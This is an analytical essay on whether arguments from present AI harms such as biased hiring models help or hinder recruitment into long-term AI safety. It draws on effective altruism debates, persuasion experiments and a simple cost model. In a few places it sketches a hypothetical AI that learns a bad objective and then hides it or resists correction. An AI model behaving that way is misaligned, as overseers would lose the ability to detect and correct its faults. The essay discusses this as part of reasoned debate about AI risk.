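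The researcher studies biased hiring models because she wants fewer people to lose jobs because of them. She also hopes that some of her students will go on to work on alignment. Most students would probably not mind if they found out, just as pupils don't mind that their chemistry teacher hopes some of them will become chemists. What she tells them about hiring models supports working on hiring models, and she wants them to do that work. If she later suggests alignment to one of them, she will need to give a further argument. Students would have a grievance only if her hope distorted her teaching, for example if she talked her best students out of jobs in fairness without telling them why.

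Critch seems close to this position. He told his interviewer it was very bad that computer scientists had taken so long to admit that an algorithm could bring racial bias into court hearings. He also thought that people worried about extinction should cooperate with people worried about unfair lending, because researchers used to discussing one kind of harm will find it easier to discuss others. So he had a strategic reason to support near-term work, but he stated it in public and also seemed to care about the harm itself.

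An organiser who cares only about alignment might run a weekend workshop on fairness because it attracts good programmers, note which of them are quickest, and invite those to an alignment course. He tells the participants that he wants to reduce discrimination. They would very likely object if they learned the truth, even if the teaching was excellent, because they took his interest in discrimination as a reason to trust his advice about which problems to study and whom to work with. He would cancel the workshop if it stopped producing applicants for the alignment course, however much it did for fairness, and a participant planning a career around his support would want to know that.

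Whether his argument supports his conclusion depends on what he says in the invitation. If he writes that anyone who cares about discrimination should naturally take the alignment course next, he is doing to the participants what Alice did to Bob. If he instead made a full and careful case for alignment that didn't rely on fairness, his argument would be sound, but he would still have lied about why he ran the workshop.

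He might argue that the lie is justified if the course slightly lowers the chance of human extinction, even if it hurts some programmers' feelings. But that argument would excuse nearly any deception, and people who learn that he reasons this way have grounds to doubt everything else he tells them. Their doubt would make his work harder, because he needs them to believe him about a danger that they can't yet observe and must judge partly by trusting people like him.

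Now suppose the organiser says in the advertisement that a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk is paying for the workshop, that the workshop will teach fairness properly, and that he hopes some participants will later apply for the alignment course. Some people will stay away. Others may come and still dislike seeing their field treated as a first step towards his. But they can't complain that he deceived them, and they can allow for his motives when they listen to his advice. The timing matters because if he tells them only in the last hour of the weekend, they will already have given him their time.

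Being open doesn't make a weak argument for alignment a good one. If attendance collapses once he is open, that is some evidence that people would have minded the secret, although some may stay away because they think extinction is a silly subject and never read further.

### The parallel charge against effective altruism

Effective altruists have faced a similar accusation since at least 2015, that their movement uses global poverty to recruit people and then steers them towards AI. Gleiberman (2023) makes this accusation in the most detail, in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*. She spent four years reading the movement's public forums and websites without taking part, and based her account on 4,836 texts. She argues that the public associates phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" with malaria nets and deworming pills, while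 committed members associate them mainly with preventing extinction, especially from AI. Because the words stay the same, she argues, recruits can move from one meaning to the other in small steps.

In 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, described its outreach as a funnel that many people enter with a casual interest and a few follow to the committed core. This isn't dishonest in itself, since any organisation has more casual supporters than staff. Gleiberman finds better evidence of intent in forum posts. In 2011, a school student remarked that a careers organisation, later called 80,000 Hours, always seemed to talk about saving lives. A leader in a related group, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly right, and that it should talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. In 2013,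 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism only because it raised visibility and eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, wrote that its proponents should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

Recruits reacted in different ways. One came for the recommended poverty charities, took several years to accept the case for existential risk, and "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy with the focus on the far future but uneasy that the public material gave it so little space. With some exaggeration, he compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church. An anonymous former employee was disturbed to hear people say, with a wink, that poverty was just there to get people in the door.

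Gleiberman prioritized posts by leaders and posts about outreach. These posts are good evidence that some influential people recommended keeping quiet about AI, but not of how many recruits felt misled. People in the movement also disagreed about this tactic. Ozy Brennan, a blogger within it, urged effective altruists in 2017 to name whichever cause they thought best, even if it put people off. A 2019 guide for local groups warned that mentioning only popular causes could mislead newcomers. The interest in AI was not exactly secret. 80,000 Hours had put AI at or near the top of its public list of problems since 2016, and Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", though recruits would have had to read past the introductory material to find it.

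Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* (2024), by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, draws largely on Gleiberman's work but goes further, claiming that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Some of its evidence does not support this. It quotes one founder, William MacAskill, who observed in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by arguments about existential risk. MacAskill's remark describes a pattern but does not show a plan to deceive anyone. Weiss-Blatt also claims that Oliver Habryka, who helps to direct funding in the movement, wanted to keep supporting other causes only to preserve its public image. But in the passage she quotes, the main reason Habryka gives is that dropping them would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. He accepts that people joined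 with certain expectations and thinks that the movement owes them something for it.

A milder complaint comes from inside the movement. The organiser of a student group in Bath wrote *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* in 2025, after a member interested in conservation and plant biology was surprised that about half of the organisations at a conference for newcomers worked on AI. The organiser admitted to mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to passing students, and called the usual silence about the movement's priorities "deception by omission". The organiser suggested that introductory courses include figures on where the money and jobs are. One possible drawback is that only people who already agree with those priorities would then join. The organiser answered that the movement already selects for such people,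 but does so after others have wasted their time on it.

Several commenters defended the movement. One pointed out that "cause-neutral", the usual phrase in introductions, means being willing to consider any cause and then ranking causes by scale, neglect and how much extra effort would help, not giving them all equal weight. Someone who does this sincerely may conclude that AI matters most, just as an impartial judge must eventually find for one side. This is a fair answer to the accusation that the principle is a sham, but it doesn't answer the complaint about omission, as the commenter largely conceded. The student from Bath could accept that the ranking was honest and still wish someone had told her the result before she went to London.

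Another defence is that the poverty work is real. A second commenter doubted that most of the movement's money went to AI, since GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, still handled the largest sum each year. *EA is more than longtermism* also uses grant records to test the claim that effective altruists care only about the long-term future. A recruit who gives to a malaria charity hasn't been cheated if the charity buys nets. *Big tent effective altruism is very important* describes an effort to introduce donors to the wider movement without belittling those who can't change career. That is closer to the fairness researcher's approach than to the secretive organiser's, provided the people making the introductions don't privately regard the donations as bait.

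Effective altruists can also argue that the reason they give recruits does lead to their conclusion. The principle of doing the most good with limited resources supports malaria nets for someone who thinks we can't influence the distant future, and it may support work on AI for someone who thinks we can. Bob had no such principle connecting discrimination to learning from human feedback. But many people joined because the movement asked for evidence from randomised trials, and no trial can show that a piece of research has made extinction less likely. Gleiberman notes that "evidence and reason" came to mean estimates of expected value, which multiply the size of a benefit by a guess at its probability. For a recruit who joined because she distrusted such guesses, the reason she was given for joining counts against working on AI.

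The practice has not disappeared. Salon (2022) warned readers to be wary of how the movement's leaders presented their views, given its emphasis on marketing. An explanation of effective altruism in 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, still starts with how many people a sum of money could save from blindness, although the article later reports that the movement puts more effort into preventing extinction by AI than into any other cause. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a trend of people who once called themselves effective altruists now saying only that they work on AI safety. This may make the complaint less common, because anyone they recruit will at least know what the job is.

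All of these complaints concern poverty, conservation or effective altruism in general, so they are indirect evidence of how near-term AI ethics researchers would feel about being used in the same way. These researchers might well object more strongly. A donor who learns that her recruiter cared mainly about AI has still paid for some bed nets, but a fairness researcher who learns the same thing may find that her supposed ally values her field mainly as a source of staff. She could then reasonably refuse the next invitation from anyone in AI safety, including people who had been honest with her. The two fields already have little goodwill toward each other, and Bristow and colleagues observe that the perceived conflict between them affects how far people who work on AI can trust one another and collaborate.

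## The objection that weak arguments drive away careful sceptics

An organiser who is open about his motives can still give his students a bad argument for worrying about advanced AI. The repulsion claim concerns the damage that the bad argument does. In its strongest form, it says that weak arguments from present harms drive away the people whom long-term safety can least afford to lose. That takes five premises:

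1. Some of the arguments that people use to get from present harms to long-term risk are weak.
2. Careful listeners notice this.
3. They assume that they have heard the best case available.
4. They therefore discount better arguments that they meet later.
5. They are the people whom long-term safety research needs most.

The objection needs all five claims to be true. If careful listeners notice the weakness but blame it on a poor lecturer, they have only wasted an hour. If they turn away but are no more useful than anyone else, the field has lost some recruits, who can be subtracted from those it gained.

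The premises are also in some tension, because someone careful enough to see that an argument fails should also know that people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. If she dismisses the conclusion anyway, the most plausible explanation is that she is short of time. A machine-learning researcher can't investigate every alarming claim she hears, and ignoring those whose advocates argue badly is a sensible rule, even though it will mislead her in this case if long-term risk is real.

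### From biased classifiers to extinction

One weak argument is "today's classifiers are biased, so tomorrow's AI may destroy us". A classifier is a model that sorts things into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject. Many classifiers are biased, but it doesn't follow that tomorrow's AI may destroy us.

Part of the trouble is that "may" is ambiguous. If it means only that nobody can rule the disaster out, the same is true of many other things, and the conclusion gives nobody a reason to change careers. If it means that the disaster is likely enough to deserve years of work, the argument needs more support. A classifier only produces labels, so the argument must give a reason to think that future systems will make plans, acquire resources and resist correction. It must also show why the fault behind the bias is likely to persist in those systems, and why people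 are unlikely to notice and fix it first, as they sometimes do with biased classifiers.

Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation for long-term safety, illustrated the last gap in a talk to Stanford students, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020). He gave the example of a spaceship to Mars. Most possible designs don't carry enough food for the journey, but nobody needs to campaign about this, because the people who build and board the ship don't want to starve. Shlegeris called this "a really good default argument" against working on a problem in advance. Anyone who thinks AI safety is important has to explain why AI safety is different.

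A repaired version of the argument might go as follows. Developers train systems on something they can measure, which is often a poor stand-in for what they want, as with the biased hiring model. Companies are trying to build systems that can plan and act for long periods with little supervision. If such a system learned a bad objective, it might have reason to hide this or to prevent anyone from correcting it, so the usual process of noticing and fixing faults could fail. The risk deserves some work because nobody has a reliable way to rule it out and some of the research that might help can begin now.

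This is a much better argument, but the hiring model supports only its first part. The rest needs separate evidence about what systems companies will build, how those systems will behave and whether early research helps. A lecturer with ten minutes left in a class on fairness probably won't have time to cover all of this, and would do better to keep to the smaller claim that designers can fail to specify what they want.

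### Who has complained, and about what

Most published complaints that advocates have put people off are not about near-term ethics. Shlegeris reported the best known one in the same talk. A student asked whether a movement that starts too early and fizzles out might make it harder to start another when it matters. Shlegeris replied that some people think MIRI "completely screwed up AI safety for everyone by being crazy on the internet". By their account, MIRI convinced a lot of "weird nerds" who weren't very capable, and "poisoned the field" for everyone else. They say that when they raise AI safety with respected friends in machine learning, the friends think it is stupid because they once met an annoying rationalist (a member of an online community, close to MIRI, that is devoted to better reasoning).

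Shlegeris was describing other people's opinion of his employer, MIRI. He called the concern real and a strong consideration against building the field early, but he did not estimate how many researchers had reacted this way. The complaint was about strange advocates who talked directly about AGI, not about near-term work such as research on biased classifiers. It supports the idea that a bad first encounter can spoil later ones, but a critic of MIRI might even have recommended near-term work as a more respectable introduction.

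Later interviews suggest the same. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people who work in the field named mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views, though answers varied a good deal and there was no consensus. These were insiders' impressions of why outsiders stay away, and none of those three mistakes involves relying on present harms.

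One commenter on the EA Forum came closer to an objection about near-term ethics in particular, in a reply to *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*. The post argues that the safety community is in greater danger of a backlash if it fails to engage with near-term work. The commenter thought the people who build AI regard most people in near-term safety as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", and suggested that those who worry about extinction should clearly set themselves apart. On this view, near-term work would put engineers off through its reputation. That could affect more than careful sceptics, since an engineer who resents being scolded about bias may never judge whether the arguments are weak.

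In *Effective outreach*, rsturrock (2021) proposed a randomised trial to test the general mechanism, called "idea inoculation". Participants would see strong, weak or unrelated arguments, and researchers would then measure how receptive they were to effective altruism. The trial concerned the movement's principles in general, so it would not have tested arguments from biased algorithms. rsturrock also suggested that people who could have an unusually high impact may be unusually thorough and quick to dismiss badly presented ideas. The trial would have examined whether this makes them more or less susceptible to inoculation.

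### What experiments on weak arguments found

The word "inoculation" comes from William McGuire, a psychologist who studied how people could protect themselves from "brainwashing". In Scientific American's *There's a Psychological 'Vaccine' against Misinformation*, a researcher traces his own work on misinformation to McGuire's studies from the 1960s. McGuire used truisms, beliefs that almost everyone holds and almost nobody has had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students' belief in a truism could fall sharply after they read an attack on it, but it fell much less if they had first read an essay that raised and refuted some counterarguments. A 1961 paper by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that this protection extended to counterarguments the essay had not mentioned. The Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure*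 describes the method as presenting a weakened argument that people can refute, which makes them more resistant to stronger ones later.

For many people, "computers won't wipe out humanity" was once a belief of this kind. A student who hears a weak argument against it and works out why the argument fails has in effect given herself McGuire's treatment. If his result carries over, she will be harder to persuade with good arguments, including ones that have nothing to do with bias. Of the classic experiments, McGuire's comes closest to the repulsion claim, because he measured what happened when a stronger argument followed a weaker one.

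But McGuire gave his students the refutation, which a lecturer who believes his own argument won't do. A student who merely finds the lecture unimpressive may not have refuted anything. McGuire also measured resistance over days, while a researcher may have years to reconsider. And the safety of AI is no longer much of a truism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Someone can dislike AI without expecting extinction, but she has probably heard somebody attack the idea that it is harmless.

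Weak evidence can also backfire immediately. In *When good evidence goes bad* (2011), Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people to judge the likelihood of outcomes such as the success of a public policy. Participants who first read about a weak cause that made the outcome slightly more likely judged it less likely than those who had read nothing did, although other participants agreed that the evidence was supportive. In another experiment, weak positive evidence made people less willing to bet on a result in the 2010 US congressional elections. Fernbach and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the cause they are given and overlook others. In the same way, a student who hears about biased classifiers might estimate the risk from AI by asking how a classifier could kill everyone, and give a lower estimate than if they had heard nothing.

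However, this finding doesn't support the premise that listeners assume they have heard the best case available, because Fernbach and his colleagues tested that explanation and ruled it out for their own result. The premise may still be true of lectures. If a referee praises a job applicant only for being punctual, the reader reasonably concludes that the referee had nothing better to report. A student can reason in the same way about a specialist in AI safety, who presumably knows the best arguments and wants to persuade her. She has much less reason to do so when a fairness lecturer mentions extinction in passing, because he may not know the better arguments. The effect that Fernbach and his colleagues found would also be easier to undo than this inference, since the lecturer could remind students of other ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

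Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's experiments are the best evidence that some listeners notice weak arguments more than others do. In 1979 they had students hear either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final examination. Some students believed the exam might be introduced at their own university, and others believed it was proposed for a distant one. Students who thought the exam might affect them were persuaded more by the strong arguments and less by the weak ones than students who thought it wouldn't. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo reported that adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement among uninvolved students but not among involved ones.

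In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris found a similar pattern among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait closer to carefulness than involvement is. These people's opinions depended more on the quality of the arguments than other people's did. A lecturer who adds a few loose remarks about biased algorithms to an otherwise good talk may therefore persuade only the students who aren't thinking hard.

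Petty and Cacioppo chose their weak arguments by testing them on other students and keeping those that provoked mostly unfavourable thoughts, so it is less surprising that these arguments put attentive people off. Arguments that are logically weak but don't provoke objections might have a different effect. The step from biased classifiers to dangerous AI may be one of these, since many people find it quite natural. The students in the experiments also gave their opinions straight after the message, so the results can't show whether a bad argument makes people discount a good one they hear a year later.

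### Weaknesses in the direct case

If bridging arguments repel careful people, the obvious alternative is to leave out present harms and argue for long-term risk directly. But the direct case can look weak too, including to some sympathetic insiders.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel criticised the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in essays by Yudkowsky. He thought they often relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and "goals", and on toy thought experiments that might not be strong evidence of anything. Many of the scenarios involved a single system whose abilities suddenly jump, which he saw no clear reason to expect. Other arguments assumed that a machine could not learn human preferences because nobody can state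 them precisely. But machine learning had already produced systems that recognise faces, even though nobody can specify precisely what a face looks like.

Garfinkel also criticised a common argument for instrumental convergence, which says that the AI systems we build will probably be destructive because most possible goals would lead a powerful system to do something destructive. He replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one combination has them all closed. Nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers don't choose designs at random. We can't predict what AI systems will want just by counting possible goals, because we also need to know whether the process that produces the systems favours safe ones.

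Garfinkel's view of progress also affects the argument from present harms. If AI improves gradually, he expects minor versions of a safety problem to appear before catastrophic ones. Present failures would then be better evidence about future systems than if one machine suddenly overtook everybody. But gradual progress would also give people more time to notice the problem and deal with it. A lecturer who uses today's failures as a warning therefore has to assume that progress will be gradual enough to make them relevant, and also explain why such warnings won't be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

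In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety as a high priority, because several other concerns about AI seemed plausible and few people were working on them. This counts against the idea that careful people who find flaws in one argument will abandon the subject. But it is only one case, and he already had a job in the field and knew the other arguments. An outsider who noticed the same flaws might have stopped reading.

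Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, pointed out that some insiders had seen the problems long before. Garfinkel agreed and mentioned that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He also thought that people often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. If the public case sounded more confident than its proponents were, careful outsiders were judging a worse argument than the one insiders believed. Shlegeris tried to avoid this by telling his audience where he thought his own case was weakest. He split it into five steps, from "AGI would be a big deal" to "my research is the good kind", and gave each a probability. Multiplied together, they came to about 14 per cent, which was lower than his enthusiasm for the work would suggest.

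### Whether arguments matter this much

Some people in AI safety think that participants in such debates overestimate the influence of arguments, because machine-learning researchers respond mainly to what their colleagues approve of. In a 2022 online discussion of why so few of these researchers talked seriously about AGI, a former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab said that when people brought up the risks over lunch, colleagues found the subject distracting, and rude because it implied that their shared work might be harmful. Bringing it up also lowered the speaker's status. Many of the same colleagues took unfair hiring and pay very seriously, since these were already moral issues in their communities. The former researcher concluded that most engineers think about the ethics of their work when other people reward them for it, and that better arguments would achieve little.

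If this is right, a lecturer's bad argument does little harm as long as respectable people seem to accept it. The annoying rationalist is then a bigger problem, because he makes the subject embarrassing however well he argues. Near-term ethics might still help, as Critch hoped, by making harm easier to discuss. The discussion's opening post recommended the simpler remedy of speaking bluntly, because researchers who privately worry about AGI rarely tell their colleagues, so each of them thinks the worry is odder than it is.

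The former researcher's account is one person's memory of one lab. Another participant in the same discussion did care about the quality of the arguments. He or she found the existing ones unconvincing, and suspected that effective altruists accepted them mostly because people who were already persuaded are the ones who join in. The two accounts could easily describe different people, and weak arguments can put sceptics off as long as enough of them care about argument quality. Studies of how AI researchers react to particular risk arguments are a better guide than recollections to how many such sceptics there are.

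Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has criticised introductions to effective altruism that start with the moral importance of future generations, and proposed stating the empirical case for existential risk directly. He thinks an audience will accept only so many strange ideas, so a speaker should concentrate on the claim that matters most. If there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction in his own lifetime, and fewer than 500 people are working on the problem, he thinks that is reason enough to work on it. Listeners don't need to accept a theory about the distant future or worry about biased algorithms, so the speaker never has to connect biased classifiers to extinction. *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* offers a related reason, that people barely care about what might happen even twenty years from now. Both recommend talking about a catastrophe that could come soon, which is quite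 different from talking about the harms of existing systems.

Critics replied that an important problem isn't enough, because there must also be a plan to reduce it. One of them supposed that $100 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Over seven generations of eight billion people, that is about $1,780 per life saved, compared with about $4,500 for a malaria programme. The extinction estimate is so uncertain that the critic saw no clear reason to change careers over the difference. Another participant thought that less than $10 billion would be enough, which would cut the cost per life by at least a factor of ten. The exchange shows that a short pitch can leave out steps that careful people will want to see. Nanda's 1 per cent figure also needs a defence, and anyone who asks for one will soon reach the arguments that Garfinkel criticised.

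### How many losses would cancel the gains

An invented example shows how the repulsion claim could matter even if near-term outreach recruits more people than it repels. Suppose that a series of talks linking biased algorithms to long-term risk reaches 1,000 people. 3 per cent take up long-term safety who would not otherwise have done so, and 2 per cent who would have taken it up now never will. Let each person lost be worth *w* times as much to the field as each person gained. The net result, measured in people gained, is

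1,000 × (0.03 − 0.02*w*) = 30 − 20*w*.

If each careful sceptic would have contributed as much as a typical recruit, *w* is 1 and the field gains 10 people. The talks break even when *w* is 1.5. If each sceptic would have contributed three times as much, the field loses the equivalent of 30 typical recruits, even though it has 10 more members than it would have had without the talks.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a loss or a recruit. A student who leaves the talk as a firmer sceptic, but who would never have worked on AI safety anyway, is not one of the 2 per cent lost. If only half of the apparent losses are real, the talks break even when each person lost is worth 3 recruits. If instead half of the apparent recruits would have come without the talks, the break-even ratio is 0.75, so the field is worse off even when everyone is worth the same.

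The value of *w* also depends on whether the aim is to win over voters or recruit researchers. Transformer argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance "may be the gateway that gets x-risk on the table" in politics. Each voter has one vote, so *w* should be close to 1 there, and an argument that wins over more people than it loses is probably worth using. In research, a few people may do much of the important work. If they are also the ones who check arguments most carefully, *w* could be well above 1.5, and an argument that helps in politics could hurt research recruitment.

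A talk that breaks even only does as well as saying nothing, and the organisers could give a different one. Suppose a more careful talk gains 2 per cent and loses 0.5 per cent, for a net result of 20 − 5*w*. It wins fewer recruits than the original, but does better overall whenever *w* is above two-thirds. If everyone is worth the same (*w* = 1), the careful talk gains the field 15 people and the original gains 10.

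## Whether the two concerns compete or support each other

A talk on biased algorithms can lead someone to long-term safety only if worrying about one danger from AI leaves her willing to worry about another. People on both sides have doubted that it does. If people have a fixed amount of concern, a student who learns about discriminatory hiring models has less left for the risk of extinction, and near-term work draws people away from long-term safety. But near-term work could help recruit people, even when nobody mentions catastrophe, if worrying about one danger from AI makes others more believable.

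The answer may differ for opinions, careers and money. A person can easily worry about both concerns at once, but she can't work full time on both, and money a foundation spends on one isn't available for the other. Most of the evidence is about opinions.

### The argument that long-term safety distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, also quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

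Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more moderate case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that near-term work on accountability and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They object to ranking problems by multiplying the size of a possible benefit by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The project then saves a million lives on average, a benefit no reform of hiring could match. Loi and colleagues think such calculations rest on guesses presented as measurements and leave no room for rights, which on many moral views cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere.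 They argue that the two perspectives will stay at odds as long as this method dominates, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

They also point to money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. Its fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy.

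The objection to expected-value calculations applies to people who rank problems by the number of future lives, but not to Nanda, who argues from the chance of extinction in his own lifetime. Someone who agrees with him could treat discrimination as urgent too. The $336 million is evidence that alignment has rich supporters, but it doesn't show that fairness research lost funding, since a foundation of this kind might otherwise have spent the money on malaria or pandemics.

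*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype distracts people from harms AI is causing today. Both steps need evidence. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT made people both keen to invest in AI and worried about where it was heading. Even if talk of extinction did attract investors, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to bias. The paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend regulating themselves could distract from present harms, but it questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

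The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but has withdrawn it. In an explanation quoted in the post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he says he thinks distraction has not happened in individual opinions or in the coalitions that lobby governments. He also thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind deserves some weight because he used to argue the opposite, but it is one observer's reading of US politics.

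Others think the institutional question is still open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Surveys of the public can't settle this, because researchers would have to compare what regulators worked on and what funders paid for with an estimate of what both would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

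All of this concerns the effect of long-term worries on near-term ones, whereas the gateway claim depends on the reverse effect. The argument still matters for recruitment, because a fairness researcher has a reason to stay out of long-term safety if she believes it takes attention and money from her field, whether or not it does.

### Yudkowsky's forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about ethics in a 2010s exchange recorded in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong. A Cornell computer scientist had written that AI researchers were starting to think seriously about bad outcomes, and mentioned a seminar on the societal and ethical challenges of AI and a well-attended talk by a labour economist. Yudkowsky replied that he expected such "ethical" discussion to have a negative net effect and to be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from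 the technical work that decides whether things turn out well. He wrote that the ethics of building a bridge is to not have it fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is working out how.

The post explains why he thought the technical work was so different. In his view, the first AGI should do the least that would stop later ones from destroying the world, using the least dangerous kind of reasoning. He thought a good test problem was to get a system to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive. This would take great intelligence but very little moral judgement. If the developers had to settle the nature of morality before their system could do it safely, they would have chosen a bad design. Debating whose values AI should serve would therefore not help solve this problem.

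A seminar on near-term AI ethics takes people away from long-term AI safety only if they would otherwise have worked on alignment. If they would otherwise have gone to a seminar on an unrelated subject, such as databases, long-term safety loses no one, and a few of them may become curious about it.

Commenters disagreed about whether near-term ethics helps or hurts work on existential risk. One compared it with global poverty, which did not seem to have hurt the movement against existential risk. MIRI had found many of its supporters among effective altruists, and the commenter thought that discussing near-term problems might make academics more willing to discuss technical ones. Another replied that Yudkowsky had been talking about the ethics of AGI, not of existing systems. This commenter also doubted that near-term ethics would help, having seen people dismiss existential risk and then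 propose action on some near-term ethical issue, apparently to be conciliatory. Such proposals do nothing to reduce existential risk, and the commenter thought people would make them less often if they did not associate the two subjects.

A third commenter expected the discussion to become political. They thought people would confuse the risk from AGI with questions they might also ask about cameras or factories, such as whether a system was biased or whether governments were using it to spy. Another commenter replied that AI safety was already political, mainly because people disagreed about whether the research was worth doing at all, and that some people thought ethics would help with that.

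If the remark about olive branches is right, near-term work gives people something respectable to do about AI, and they do it instead of considering the risk of extinction. Unlike the repulsion claim, this doesn't require them to have heard any argument, weak or otherwise. But the commenter's evidence was a few remembered conversations with people who had already dismissed existential risk, and they might have dismissed it even without near-term work to turn to.

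*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* mainly argues that learning about a new danger from AI rarely makes people less afraid of the others. But it also makes a more recent complaint, that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well" for existential ones in Washington. It claims that the word "safety" has become so unpopular there that officials stop listening before anyone can explain. The post offers no data for this complaint.

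A commenter on the same post described how efforts to prevent extinction could help with near-term harms without the reverse being true. If governments halted the development of more powerful AI to prevent extinction, they would also gain time to deal with biased systems and lost jobs, so people worried about extinction have reason to welcome concern about these problems. But someone who thinks that bias is the real problem may look for a narrow fix, and may draw money and talent away from alignment to get it. That fix could solve bias completely without reducing the risk of extinction.

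### Joining the fields without recruiting anyone

Some people want the two fields to cooperate because they think both would do better work. Baum, who thought that concern about near-term effects might spread to long-term ones, also proposed a different division, between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. He thought this mattered more than the division between near-term and long-term concerns. Fairness researchers and alignment researchers would both belong to the group that wants AI to benefit society.

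Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a related proposal in 2021, based on the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. For example, both groups might support compulsory audits of AI systems, one because audits expose discrimination and the other because they might reveal dangerous capabilities. Neither group has to persuade the other, so the agreement could succeed without recruiting anyone into long-term AI safety.

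*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns more closely, arguing that the social and political effects of present systems could make other existential risks worse even if nobody builds a misaligned AGI. Loi and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then cannot coordinate well enough to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misalignment, and criticize longtermists for neglecting it. A fairness researcher who accepted this argument would have a reason to care about extinction but could keep doing the same work, so she would not count as a recruit.

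AI safety researchers have disagreed about how closely to connect long-term safety with near-term work. Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious and inoffensive products. Frustrated users might then conclude that alignment means making AI inoffensive, and turn against it. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, accepted this worry but opposed separating the two. He held that harms short of extinction are important safety problems in themselves, and he wanted the field to make allies.

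Critics of Casper's post agreed with most of what he wrote about near-term harms but not with his title. One pointed out that safety research has to imagine the capabilities of future systems and look for failures in advance. Some of its questions, such as how to detect deception, would be hard to study in a field devoted to current applications. Another person feared that funders would pay for work that resembles alignment but misses its core, and complained that whenever the field coins a term for what it means, other people start using it to mean something else. The reply was that a field can accept allies readily and still be strict about what it funds. Another critic thought a near-term problem should still have to compete on its scale, neglect and tractability, and suggested recommender systems as a good candidate because they are widely used and companies have little incentive to fix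 them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the best evidence of how researchers in the two fields treat each other in print. They used a language model to score engagement and integration from 1 to 4, and counted a 3 or 4 as high. The combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
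| Radical confrontation: rejecting or discrediting the other field | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: setting the concerns side by side | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: facing disagreements while working on shared problems | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational toward the other field. Some argued that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. But the numbers are small, since only 163 papers engaged with the other field and 32 of those were confrontational.

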